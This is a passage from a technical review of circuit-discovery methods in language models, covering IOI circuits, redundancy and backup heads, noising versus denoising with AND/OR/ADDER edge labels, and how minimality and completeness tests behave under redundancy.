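If both causes are present, both runs should fail. The second run is especially useful because it leaves B intact and removes only the 1,062 edges that belong to A alone.

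The search may also make the complement fail. Its objective includes a completeness term, and the paper measures completeness by the complement's accuracy. This term favors including any edge whose loss would disable the model, whether or not that edge is specific to the task. Near-chance accuracy in the complement is then partly a result of the selection, so it is weaker evidence than it would be for a circuit found without that term.

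*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that even the three-edge path is replaceable. The answer to an IOI prompt can be the first name, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", or the second, as in "John and Mary … John gave a drink to". When the researchers searched on each name order separately and prohibited the three edges, they again found sparse subgraphs that performed well.

This doesn't show that the model has another mechanism for IOI. If every prompt has the names in the same order, a subgraph can score 100% by always choosing the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name is repeated. Testing each subgraph on the other order would settle the question, because one that relies on position would be wrong nearly every time.

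### The counting argument for many circuits

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits with little overlap. Suppose each edge changes the logits by a roughly fixed amount, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. GPT-2 small has about 10^1937 different subsets of 1,000 edges. If there are fewer distinguishable sums than subsets, at least two subsets must have nearly the same sum. Under a stronger version of this condition, at least two subsets with nearly the same sum also have little overlap. If the right answer's logit is well above the others, small differences in the sum won't change the prediction.

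The number of distinguishable sums grows quickly with the number of prompts, because the two circuits have to match on every prompt. If the tolerance equals the largest effect any one edge can have, the counting argument guarantees a match on at most 586 logits for circuits of 1,000 edges, or 293 prompts with two names each. Matches may well exist for larger sets of prompts, but counting alone doesn't guarantee them.

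A more basic limitation is that the two circuits match each other, but not necessarily the model. In the additive version of the ten-head example, heads 1 to 4 and heads 5 to 8 both score 4, so they match perfectly, but the intact model scores 10. The theorem separately assumes that each circuit's logits stay close to the full model's. It explains how faithful circuits could have substitutes, but it doesn't show that sparse faithful circuits exist or that the model normally uses several of them.

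### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different also behave differently. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data of the Pythia models, and added a control condition that mixed words from all four. In every condition, the task was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. They used ACDC with resampling ablation to extract three circuits for each condition in each of five models, 75 in total.

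All of these circuits pass the complement test. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% (one prompt in 225) in the other six. Chance is close to zero here because the model picks one token from its whole vocabulary, so these accuracies are near chance, as 46% is when the choice is between two names.

The circuits nevertheless differ considerably. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. This difference is statistically reliable but tiny compared with the variation between repeated runs on the same band. Only 21–27% of the edges from any one band appeared in all three of its runs.

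The researchers tested circuits on words from other bands to find out whether the differences matter. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words had 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits found with common words had 72% accuracy on rarer ones. This could suggest specialised mechanisms, but the circuits for rarer words were also larger, containing 3.2% of all edges for the rarest band compared with 2.5% for the most common. The four smaller models showed the same asymmetry with smaller gaps, mostly under 10 percentage points.

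In a more direct test, the researchers took the edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition and added them to the strict core, the edges common to all five conditions. If the added edges had a specialised function, they should mainly have helped on the condition they came from. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the original condition. But these edges had zero accuracy without the core, which suggests that they complete paths the core only partly contains.

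The strict core is a poor summary of what the circuits have in common. Its accuracy was 71% of a full circuit's in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. The researchers then kept every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. For the four models above 70 million parameters, this closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. They left out the smallest model because its accuracy on the task is only 30–67%, which makes the percentage unstable.

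A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99.6–103.8% of the circuits' accuracy on average, while edges found in all five recovered much less.

To check that the transfer tests could find a difference if there were one, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for recall. In these models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The ratio, which was 81–97% for word frequency, was −6% here. The method can therefore detect when different inputs use different mechanisms.

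Redundancy differs because several mechanisms may be active on the same input. Suppose a model has two complete routes for copying, both working for rare and common words. A circuit containing either route would transfer perfectly, and the test would show no difference between the two. Successful transfer thus supports the claim that the circuits do the same job, but it can't show whether the model has one way of doing it or several. The paper acknowledges that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits would give evidence specific to real redundancy in the model, as opposed to instability in the search.

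### How much the search settings matter

Both papers find that very different sets of edges can do the same job, and that these sets overlap more in heads than in edges. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern expected for copying belong to the strict core. The papers report different amounts of overlap between repeated searches. The 20 penalised IOI subgraphs share about 1% of an average subgraph's edges, while the strict core makes up 27–74% of a copying circuit, depending on the model.

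The number of runs explains only part of this. After five IOI runs without the overlap penalty, the common edges still made up about 7% of an average subgraph. The choice of model isn't the main reason either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* repeated its penalised search in Pythia-160m, which both papers study, and found only 39 common edges in subgraphs that averaged 2,215. But these subgraphs were much less accurate, at about 80%.

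The search settings appear to matter much more. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also applied other methods to IOI in GPT-2 small. Edge Pruning, like DiscoGP, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

| Search method | What the search tries to preserve | Ablation | Average edges | Edges in every run | Share of an average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | Choice between the names | Zero | 929 | 11 | 1% |
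| DiscoGP without penalty | Choice between the names | Zero | 987 | 20 | 2% |
| Edge Pruning | Choice between the names | Resampling | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| Edge Pruning | All output probabilities | Resampling | 499 | 226 | 45% |
| ACDC | All output probabilities | Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 14% |
| ACDC | All output probabilities | Resampling | 353 | 174 | 49% |

With Edge Pruning, requiring the circuit to match all output probabilities, instead of only the choice between names, raised the share that the circuits had in common from 11% to 45%. With ACDC, switching from zero ablation to resampling ablation raised it from 14% to 49%. The copying study used ACDC with resampling and tried to preserve all output probabilities, the combination that gave the most consistent circuits on IOI.

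*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that the greater consistency is partly illusory, because a search that must match the whole distribution keeps edges unrelated to choosing a name. This criticism is fair if the aim is to explain only the choice of name. But a looser objective also allows subgraphs that reach the right answer in a way the intact model may never use, especially when nearly all other edges are set to zero. Which circuits count as alternatives therefore depends on how much of the model's behaviour they must reproduce. The choice of ablation method can matter just as much for smaller units. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same group of neurons.

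It is still unclear whether GPT-2 small has several routes for IOI that all contribute in normal use, or one broad computation from which a search can extract many working subgraphs. Running the penalised search on the copying task, with resampling and a full match to the output probabilities, would show how much of the disagreement remains when the settings are the same. Removing several of the resulting circuits from the intact model, separately and together, would then show whether they can replace one another.

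### Removing a circuit and searching again

An overlap penalty discourages reusing edges, while a stricter method makes them unavailable. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used the stricter method to look for backup circuits. They studied how models choose between living and non-living continuations. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". The score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred inanimate nouns.

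Punzo and colleagues ranked edges with EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and normal activations. Averaging makes the method less likely to overlook an edge whose gradient is flat at one point. They added edges in order of rank until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the difference in score between the two kinds of prompt. They then deleted the whole circuit from the graph, ranked the remaining edges again and tested circuits of increasing size. In a separate experiment, they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked edges.

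In the table, a score of 1 means the edges fully restore the preference for a living continuation, and a score of 0 means they restore none of it.

| Model | Best new circuit after deleting the whole circuit | Best new circuit after deleting the top 20 edges | Full model without the top 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
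| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00007 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The search found no useful replacement in any of the four models. The top 20 edges were also unusually important, since the models retained at least 58% of the effect when the researchers instead removed other groups of 20 highly ranked edges.

However, the last two columns are almost identical. Once the top 20 edges were gone, the rest of the model could barely do the task, so the new search had almost nothing to find. In such cases, a second search adds little to the complement test and can miss the same contributing components. In the threshold example, no search can build a working circuit from the three voters left after seven are removed, although all three contribute in the intact model.

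Searching again is more useful when the complement fails because of interference. Suppose the complement of an additive circuit contains four heads that each add one unit to the score and four that each subtract one. The whole complement scores 0, so the complement test alone would miss the four helpful heads, but a search could select them and recover a score of 4.

The position of the deleted edges also affects the result. Punzo and colleagues found that the connection from the input to the first MLP block was among the most important in their circuits. It is also one of the three edges in the IOI path. If all later routes depend on that block, deleting the connection disables them all, so the search can't show whether they were interchangeable. A better test for backups would keep such early connections and delete only the later part of the circuit.

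Punzo and colleagues state that their check does not rule out every form of distributed redundancy. A backup might appear with another objective or other prompts, or it might need a much larger set of edges. They also repeated the original search with three random seeds and different prompts, and the circuits overlapped by 80–100%. This shows that the ranking is stable, but not that the circuit is unique. A search that always examines the ten voters in the same order would return the same four every time and miss the other 209 equally good circuits.

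### Checking every circuit in small networks

Repeated searches alone can't show whether the variation comes from the network or the search method. In a very small network, researchers can avoid this problem by testing every possible circuit. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using small MLPs trained on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output.

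*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises the results of Méloux and colleagues, who tried two strategies. They either found a circuit and then looked for an algorithm that described it, or started with an algorithm and looked for a part of the network that matched it. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

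The researchers tested every candidate, so random starting points and the order of removal can't explain these results. The networks contained several circuits that met the criteria, which shows that finding more than one circuit need not be a fault of the search. It is less certain that this carries over to language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* points out that Méloux and colleagues studied much simpler networks and defined circuits differently. Exhaustive testing is also impossible for a graph with 32,491 edges, which has 2^32,491 subsets.

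### What to report from repeated runs

Researchers who repeat a search usually summarise the results by the edges found in every run (the intersection), in any run (the union), or in most runs. These sets can behave very differently. Suppose five searches on the threshold vote return the following circuits, all of which score 10:

- heads 1, 2, 3 and 4
- heads 1, 2, 3 and 5
- heads 1, 2, 4 and 5
- heads 1, 3, 4 and 6
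- heads 2, 3, 4 and 7

| Summary | Heads | Score alone | Complement's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in every run | None | 0 | 10 |
| Found in at least three runs | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Found in any run | 1 to 7 | 10 | 0 |

Every circuit is perfect, but their intersection is empty, so a small intersection does not mean that the circuits are unreliable. The majority set works alone but leaves enough voters outside it to do the task again. The union passes both tests but lacks heads 8, 9 and 10. All three sets are worth reporting, each with its size, its score alone and the score of its complement.

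The majority set depends on the search method as well as on the model. If the five runs had covered all ten heads evenly, each head would have appeared in two circuits and the majority set would have been empty. A search that breaks ties in a fixed order would instead produce a majority set that works well, even though its members are no more important than the other heads. ACDC visits heads in numerical order by default, so researchers should vary this order, along with the prompts and random seeds, before treating the most frequent edges as special.

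Showing how the intersection and union change as runs accumulate also helps. By the end of the 20 penalised IOI runs, the intersection had stopped shrinking, but the union was still growing. The last run added 141 new edges to the union, bringing it to 7,382, or 23% of the graph. The union was therefore an incomplete list of the edges that can take part in a working subgraph. Some of its edges may also be harmless extras that the search failed to remove, so belonging to the union is weak evidence that an edge contributes.

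Edges in the intersection or the majority set may not form a connected path from input to output, because different runs can supply different pieces. The IOI study discarded any common edge that did not lie on such a path before testing its core. Researchers should test these sets with only the chosen edges running, since extra edges can supply the missing connections and inflate the score. They should also compare overlap figures with those for random sets of the same size, and measure overlap in heads and MLP blocks as well as edges, because two circuits that connect the same heads differently can look unrelated when only their edges are compared.

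## Patching in both directions to find alternative paths

Most circuit searches start from a working model and remove edges. When either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, such a search can remove one without losing the behaviour, so it may not find both. A search can also start from a run in which the model fails and put edges back one at a time. Either edge then restores the behaviour by itself, so the search finds both.

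### Noising and denoising

Both kinds of experiment need two runs. In the clean run, the input is an ordinary prompt, such as "Mary and John … John gave a drink to". In the corrupted run, the input is a similar prompt that breaks the behaviour, such as one with the second "John" changed to "Alice" so that no name occurs twice.

Noising, the same operation as resampling ablation, copies a component's output from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies a component's output from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it; a component can pass either test without passing the other.

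Suppose components A and B both feed a third component, and the score is 10 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| How A and B combine | Clean run with A corrupted | Corrupted run with A restored |
|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | 0 | 0 |
| OR (either is enough) | 10 | 10 |
| Addition (5 each) | 5 | 5 |

Corrupting A breaks the AND but leaves the OR at 10, because B still works. When both inputs are corrupted, restoring A alone fully restores the OR but has no effect on the AND, because B is still corrupted. Noising one input at a time therefore misses OR inputs, denoising one at a time misses AND inputs, and both methods find inputs whose effects add. Heimersheim and Nanda described this difference in 2024, and Chen and colleagues based a search method on it a year later.

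*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the OR case. An input X is 0 or 1, A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit containing only A matches the model on every input, and so does one containing only B, so faithfulness and circuit size give no reason to prefer one over the other. But if an experimenter sets A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1 and the circuit containing only B outputs 0. This denoising step shows that B alone is not the whole mechanism. The paper adds that this example is easy because the right intervention is known in advance, and that finding it in a large network is an open problem.

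We learn little about earlier layers from a successful denoising step. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its output already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Denoising thus finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components through which all the needed information passes, while noising also finds the head.

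### AND, OR and ADDER edges

Chen and colleagues run a circuit search in each direction, adjust the two circuits to have the same number of edges, and label each edge by where it appears:

- AND if only the noising search finds it
- OR if only the denoising search finds it
- ADDER if both find it

They also build a single circuit from both directions by combining the two effects. Their version of ACDC deletes an edge only if the changes it causes in the clean and corrupted runs add up to less than the threshold. With EAP, they add the gradient estimates from the two runs. With Edge Pruning, they train two masks separately and average them. In the table above, the combined effect of A is 10 in all three cases (10 + 0, 0 + 10 and 5 + 5), so no type of gate is at a disadvantage. The search takes at most about twice as long.

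The gates also explain why faithfulness and completeness favour different circuits. Chen and colleagues reason that the smallest fully faithful circuit has every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR, while the smallest complete circuit has every OR edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each AND. Existing searches mostly use noising and favour small circuits, so they tend to find the faithful kind. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced one such search, ACDC.

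The completeness result depends on Chen and colleagues' use of the complement test, in which removing one AND edge is enough to disable the gate. Under Wang and colleagues' subset test, a complete circuit must also be faithful, so it needs every AND edge as well.

Even for perfect gates, the labels are right only if each search finds all of a gate's edges or none of them, and a greedy search like ACDC can find only some. Suppose A₁ and A₂ form an OR. Noising deletes A₁ without any loss and then has to keep A₂, while denoising finds both. A₂ therefore appears in both circuits and gets the label ADDER, although it does the same job as A₁. One edge of each AND is also mislabeled, because greedy denoising keeps one AND edge. Gradient estimates avoid this problem, at least in theory, because they miss all of a gate's edges where greedy search would keep one.

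### Results in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues checked the labels on IOI by removing one or two edges that led to the same component. They used KL divergence to measure how much that component still affected the output.

| Edges remaining | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02–0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32–0.36 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures fit the definitions closely, but the middle row is weak evidence because it partly reflects how the edges were selected. An edge is labelled OR only if it was unimportant in the noising search, so removing it alone should have little effect. The drop from 0.27 to zero when the second OR edge is removed is more informative, as is the near match between the sum of the ADDER edges' separate contributions (0.32 + 0.36 = 0.68) and their joint contribution (0.65).

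They then removed whole circuits from the model and measured the accuracy of what was left. A lower figure means that fewer alternative paths remained. For circuits of 1,000 edges, about 3% of the graph, the results on IOI were:

| Search method | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

The combined search does best with every method, but denoising alone achieves 77–86% of the improvement, so someone who wanted only to disable the behaviour could nearly do without noising. Noising helps more when the circuit runs alone, where circuits found by denoising do clearly worse because they lack AND edges.

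Chen and colleagues also tried this on a set of harmful answers. Removing a circuit found by existing methods cut a model's accuracy at reproducing them from 93% to about 30%, and removing the combined circuit cut it to 13%. Later papers that adopt the labels and the combined search include *CLUE* (2025), on making models unlearn information, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), on how further training affects circuits.

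If OR gates make searches inconsistent, including all their edges should make repeated runs agree more. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, searching in both directions reduced the average difference by 22 edges with ACDC, 5 with EAP and 90 with Edge Pruning. These reductions are small, since two circuits of that size can differ by up to 2,000 edges. Chen and colleagues report only the reductions, so it is unclear how much variation remains. Edge Pruning's improvement might also come from averaging two masks, which tends to reduce random differences regardless of the gates. Averaging two noising masks would be a useful control.

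Chen and colleagues matched the edges found by ACDC to the classes of heads in the IOI circuit. OR inputs came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND inputs usually came from heads with different functions. For example, an induction head received AND edges from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. We would expect this pattern if the OR label marks interchangeable parts, and the search assigned the labels without using information about the heads' functions. However, the evidence is a set of circuit diagrams with no count compared against chance, and many heads in the same class are in the same or neighbouring layers.

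In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits do not differ significantly in faithfulness from existing ones, which makes it hard to show directly that they are better. This is consistent with their theory, in which a second OR edge adds nothing to the faithfulness of a circuit that already has one. EAP is an exception, because its noising circuits can miss an OR altogether, and adding denoising clearly improved them.

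### The equal-size assumption

An edge can get the wrong label just because the two circuits differ in size. If the denoising circuit is too small, it omits some ADDER edges, which then look like AND edges. If it is too large, it includes ADDER edges that the noising circuit lacks, and these look like OR edges. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges, scoring how far the labelled edges departed from the expected behaviour. The best ratio was between 1.03 and 1.12 noising edges per denoising edge, which they rounded to one.

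The noising circuit consists of AND and ADDER edges, and the denoising circuit consists of OR and ADDER edges. If the two circuits are the same size, the number of AND edges must equal the number of OR edges, regardless of the network.

Suppose a network has 10 AND edges, 30 OR edges and 60 ADDER edges. Perfect searches would find 70 edges by noising and 90 by denoising. If the researcher cuts the denoising circuit to 70 edges and the 20 lost edges are ADDER edges, they will all be mislabelled as AND edges. There will then be 30 edges labelled AND and 30 labelled OR, but two thirds of the AND labels will be wrong. A network with a lot of redundancy probably has many more OR edges than AND edges, so the assumption is least safe for the networks that most need this method.

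The proportions also vary with the search method. On the same task and model, Chen and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of the three types with ACDC but far more ADDER edges with Edge Pruning. It is therefore safer to use the labels to decide which edges to remove together than to use them to count the network's gates.

### Backups that are silent in the clean run

Denoising finds substitutes that are already active in the clean run, but it can miss true backup heads completely. It inserts what a head wrote in the clean run, and a backup writes little there because the primary heads are working. Denoising would be the right tool if backups were simple OR gates. In the backup version of the ten-head example, a backup contributes 1.6 if it runs while the primaries are missing, but nothing in the clean run. Copying its clean output into the corrupted run therefore restores nothing, and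 corrupting it in the clean run has no effect either.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated. The paper's method ablates each candidate in the intact model and again after removing a known set of primary heads, then ranks candidates by how much their effect grows after the removal.

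On IOI, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. Their method ranked the eight documented backup heads above the remaining heads in 94% of pairwise comparisons, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. This result depended on removing the name movers. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

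The 94% somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues had identified those eight heads by a similar procedure. A second result depends less on the labels. Adding the top-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The method's main limitation is that the researcher has to know which primary heads to remove.

### A vote that is neither AND nor OR

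Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their three gates leave out others, such as XOR (exactly one of two inputs), but consider them enough to cover every edge in the circuits they find. This is true by construction, because every edge that either search finds gets one of the three labels. It does not rule out edges that both searches miss.

The threshold vote in the ten-head example has such components. Any four of the ten heads produce a score of 10, so the vote is stricter than an OR and looser than an AND. The results below are derived here from Chen and colleagues' search rules, not taken from their experiments.

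Patching a single head doesn't change the score in either direction. Corrupting one head in the clean run leaves nine working heads, and the score stays at 10. Restoring one head in the corrupted run gives one working head, and the score stays at 0.

A greedy search does better because it carries earlier changes forward. Suppose it visits heads 1 to 10 in order. In the noising direction, a head stays corrupted if corrupting it made no difference, so the search removes heads 1 to 6 and keeps heads 7 to 10.

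The denoising direction mirrors the noising rule, so a head stays restored if restoring it makes no difference. Restoring heads 1, 2 and 3 has no effect, so they stay restored. Restoring head 4 makes four working heads and raises the score to 10, so the search adds head 4 to the circuit and corrupts it again before moving on. Each of heads 5 to 10 then becomes the fourth working head in turn, so the search adds them all to the circuit too.

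| Heads | Kept by noising | Kept by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No | No | None |
| 4–6 | No | Yes | OR |
| 7–10 | Yes | Yes | ADDER |

The ten heads are identical, but the method sorts them into three groups by their position in the queue. The two circuits have four and seven heads. Every effect in the search is either 0 or 10, so any threshold that makes the circuits equal also empties both.

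The combined search also keeps heads 4 to 10. That circuit scores 10 alone, and the three heads left after removing it score 0. It gets a perfect result on both tests that Chen and colleagues use, although it omits three of the ten voters.

More generally, if any k of n identical heads are enough, greedy noising keeps k of them and greedy denoising keeps n − k + 1. The two sets overlap as much as possible, because both consist of the last heads in the order. Together they miss k − 1 or n − k heads, whichever is smaller. They miss none for an OR (k = 1) or an AND (k = n), and the most when k is about half of n. Chen and colleagues could not have seen this problem in their removal results, because the effect vanished once two edges were gone, and a vote between two inputs can only require "at least one" (OR) or "both" (AND).

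Repeating the run in different orders exposes the error with little compute. If the order is random, a given voter is missed in 30% of runs, labelled OR in 30% and labelled ADDER in 40%. The chance that five runs all miss it is about 1 in 400. A component whose label keeps changing between runs may therefore belong to a vote, although effects close to the threshold could also cause this.

Gradient estimates need a different remedy. With the smooth version of the vote, each head's estimate is close to zero in the clean run and only about 0.02 in the corrupted run, so adding the two barely helps. The curve is steep only between those two states. EAP-IG averages the gradient over many points from the corrupted state to the clean one, which gives each head about 1, an equal tenth of the score. Even this fails if the vote has a sudden jump, because the gradient is then zero everywhere except at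 the jump. Conditional co-ablation can work in either case. If the jump is sudden, the set removed first must contain exactly six voters. With fewer removed, ablating another head doesn't change the score, and with more removed, the score is already 0. The exact number matters less with the smooth vote, where ablating one more head lowers the score by about 4.6 after six removals and by about 2.2 after five or seven.

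What looks like a vote in a real model may still be a sum that changes the answer only when it crosses a threshold. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about images that conflict with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from training. Ablating all 21 together changed the model's answer on some examples, and on 85.5% of those, no single-head ablation changed it. Judged by answers alone, this looks like a vote in which no single head matters. But single ablations still lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so noising with a continuous score would have found contributions that a count of changed answers missed. In the smaller PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect. An evaluator who sees no effect from single steps in either direction should therefore check the margins first, then try random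 orders or larger groups if the margins don't change either.

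## Testing minimality without discarding redundant members

Faithfulness and completeness tests can show that a circuit lacks something. Minimality tests check whether it has members it doesn't need. Redundancy complicates these tests too, because removing a head that does the same thing as nine others can have as little effect as removing a head that does nothing.

### Removing a member alone or after others

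Under the plain definition, a circuit is minimal if removing any single member v from it clearly changes its score:

|F(C∖{v}) − F(C)| is large for every v in C.

The conditional definition from Wang and colleagues lets the evaluator remove a set K of other members first. A circuit is minimal in this sense if, for every v in C, there is some K that does not contain v for which

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

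This difference is the minimality score of v for that K. The main text of the IOI study also gives a different formula, apparently by mistake, since the study's worked example and plot of the results both follow the one above. The plain definition is the case where K is empty, so any circuit that passes the plain test also passes the conditional one.

In the threshold vote, any four of the ten heads are enough to score 10. If a circuit contains all ten, each head v fails the plain test, because the other nine still score 10. The conditional test first removes a set K of other heads. If K is any six of the other nine, the remaining four heads still score 10, but removing v as well brings the score to 0. Every head therefore passes the conditional test, with a minimality score of 10. K must have exactly six members, because with fewer, at least four heads remain after v is removed, and with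 more, the score is already 0 before v is removed.

A circuit with only four of the voting heads passes the plain minimality test because it needs all four, but it omits six others that do the same thing.

| Circuit | Plain minimality | Conditional minimality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 voters | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 7 voters | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 10 voters | Fails | Passes | Passes |
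| 10 voters and an idle head | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Only the circuit with exactly the ten voters passes both conditional minimality and completeness. Conditional minimality excludes the idle head but accepts any circuit of at least four voters, so completeness is needed to exclude the circuits that are missing voters. Completeness alone would not exclude the idle head.

In the backup version, a backup scores 0 on the plain test and 1.6 once all five primaries are removed. Removing only one primary first would not be enough, because the other four backups could replace it. K works only if removing it leaves at least as many primaries missing as backups present, counting the backup under test.

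### Minimality scores for the IOI heads

Wang and colleagues report that removing each of their 26 heads changes the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original 3.56, once some set K of other heads in the circuit has been removed. For most heads, K came from the head's own class, but for the rest they had to search beyond that class.

| Heads | What K contained | Change in logit difference when the head was removed |
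|---|---|---|
| Name movers 9.9, 10.0, 9.6 | The name movers listed before it | −0.36, −0.35, +0.20 |
| Negative name movers 10.7, 11.10 | The other negative head | +0.94, +0.80 |
| S-inhibition 8.10, 7.9, 8.6, 7.3 | The other three | −0.77, −0.68, −0.62, −0.19 |
| Induction 5.5, 6.9 | The other three induction heads | −1.15, −0.49 |
| Induction 5.9, 5.8 | Both negative heads | −0.74, −0.24 |
| Duplicate token 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The other two | −1.30, −1.06, −0.45 |
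| Previous token 4.11, 2.2 | The other one | −0.97, −0.44 |
| Backups 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2, 9.7 | The name movers and the backups listed before it | −0.23, −0.23, −0.16, −0.12, −0.42, −0.14 |
| Backups 11.9, 9.0 | All other name movers of every kind | −0.04, −0.04 |

The scores range from 1% to 37% of 3.56. The test uses the absolute value, so the negative heads pass because removing them raises the score.

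The published figures are also enough to calculate the plain effects of five heads. Removing head 2.2 lowers the circuit's score from 2.62 to 2.28, a plain effect of 0.34. Removing 4.11 lowers the score by 0.87, and removing 9.9 lowers it by 0.36. Removing either negative head raises the score, by 0.65 for one and 0.51 for the other. These five heads would also pass a plain test with a 1% cut-off, but the figures don't show how many of the other 21 would.

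The duplicate token heads show signs of redundancy. Removing each of the three after the other two lowers the score by 1.30, 1.06 and 0.45, a total of 2.81. Removing all three from the intact circuit lowers it by only 2.02. The two figures would be equal if the heads' effects were additive. The total is larger because each head matters more once the others can't compensate for its removal. The S-inhibition heads' effects are much closer to additive, with a total of 2.26 and a joint loss of 2.38.

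A high minimality score shows that a head matters once K is removed, but not that it does what its label suggests. Head 9.6 passes because removing it raises the circuit's score, although it is a name mover and supports the right answer in the intact model. Perhaps other heads overcompensate for its loss. Head 11.2 has the largest effect of any backup, yet Wang and colleagues found that it writes mainly in favour of the wrong name. Removing it should therefore have raised the circuit's score, unless it behaves differently when the name movers are missing.

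### Whether a free choice of K makes the test too easy

With 26 heads, an evaluator can choose from about 34 million sets K for each head, and the head passes if any one of them gives a large enough change. A longer search therefore makes the minimality test easier to pass, whereas it makes a completeness test stricter, because there a single well-chosen K counts against the circuit.

To test heads 9.0 and 11.9, the two weakest in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues first removed all the other name movers, backups and negative heads, which left the circuit with a logit difference of 0.45. Removing either head then lowered it to 0.41. Since these figures are rounded, the true drop could be between 0.03 and 0.05, or between 0.8% and 1.4% of the original score. It is hard to say whether such a small drop, in a circuit that has already lost most of its function, means the head has a role in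 the task.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, object that the IOI tests have no reference distribution, a set of comparable results that would show how large a change must be to count. An evaluator could build one from the 118 heads outside the circuit by adding each in turn, searching for the K that makes its removal matter most, and recording the effect. The search would have to be as thorough as for the real members. If many outside heads also reached 1%, the result for 9.0 and 11.9 would mean little. However, an outside head with a large effect might be a contributor that the circuit wrongly omits.

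Another safeguard is to report how often a head matters instead of only its best result. The ten-head example allows an exact calculation over all 512 sets that exclude the head under test:

| Head | Effect with K empty | Largest effect | Share of sets with an effect | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Voter | 0 | 10 | 16% | 1.6 |
| Primary | 0.4 | 2 | 100% | 1.2 |
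| Backup | 0 | 1.6 | 50% | 0.8 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A few dozen random sets are enough to estimate the last two columns here. The estimate also makes a head less likely to pass because of one unusual K. As in the completeness test, random sets are less informative if the circuit contains many essential heads, so a low share doesn't prove that a head is idle.

### A plain criterion in symbolic regression

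The plain definition is still in use. van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a transformer for symbolic regression, which takes data points and outputs a formula that fits them. They looked for the heads and MLP blocks that make the model produce a particular operator, such as sine or addition. An evolutionary search tried many combinations of components at once, penalizing size and, more heavily, poor performance. A final pass then removed any component the circuit didn't need to perform well.

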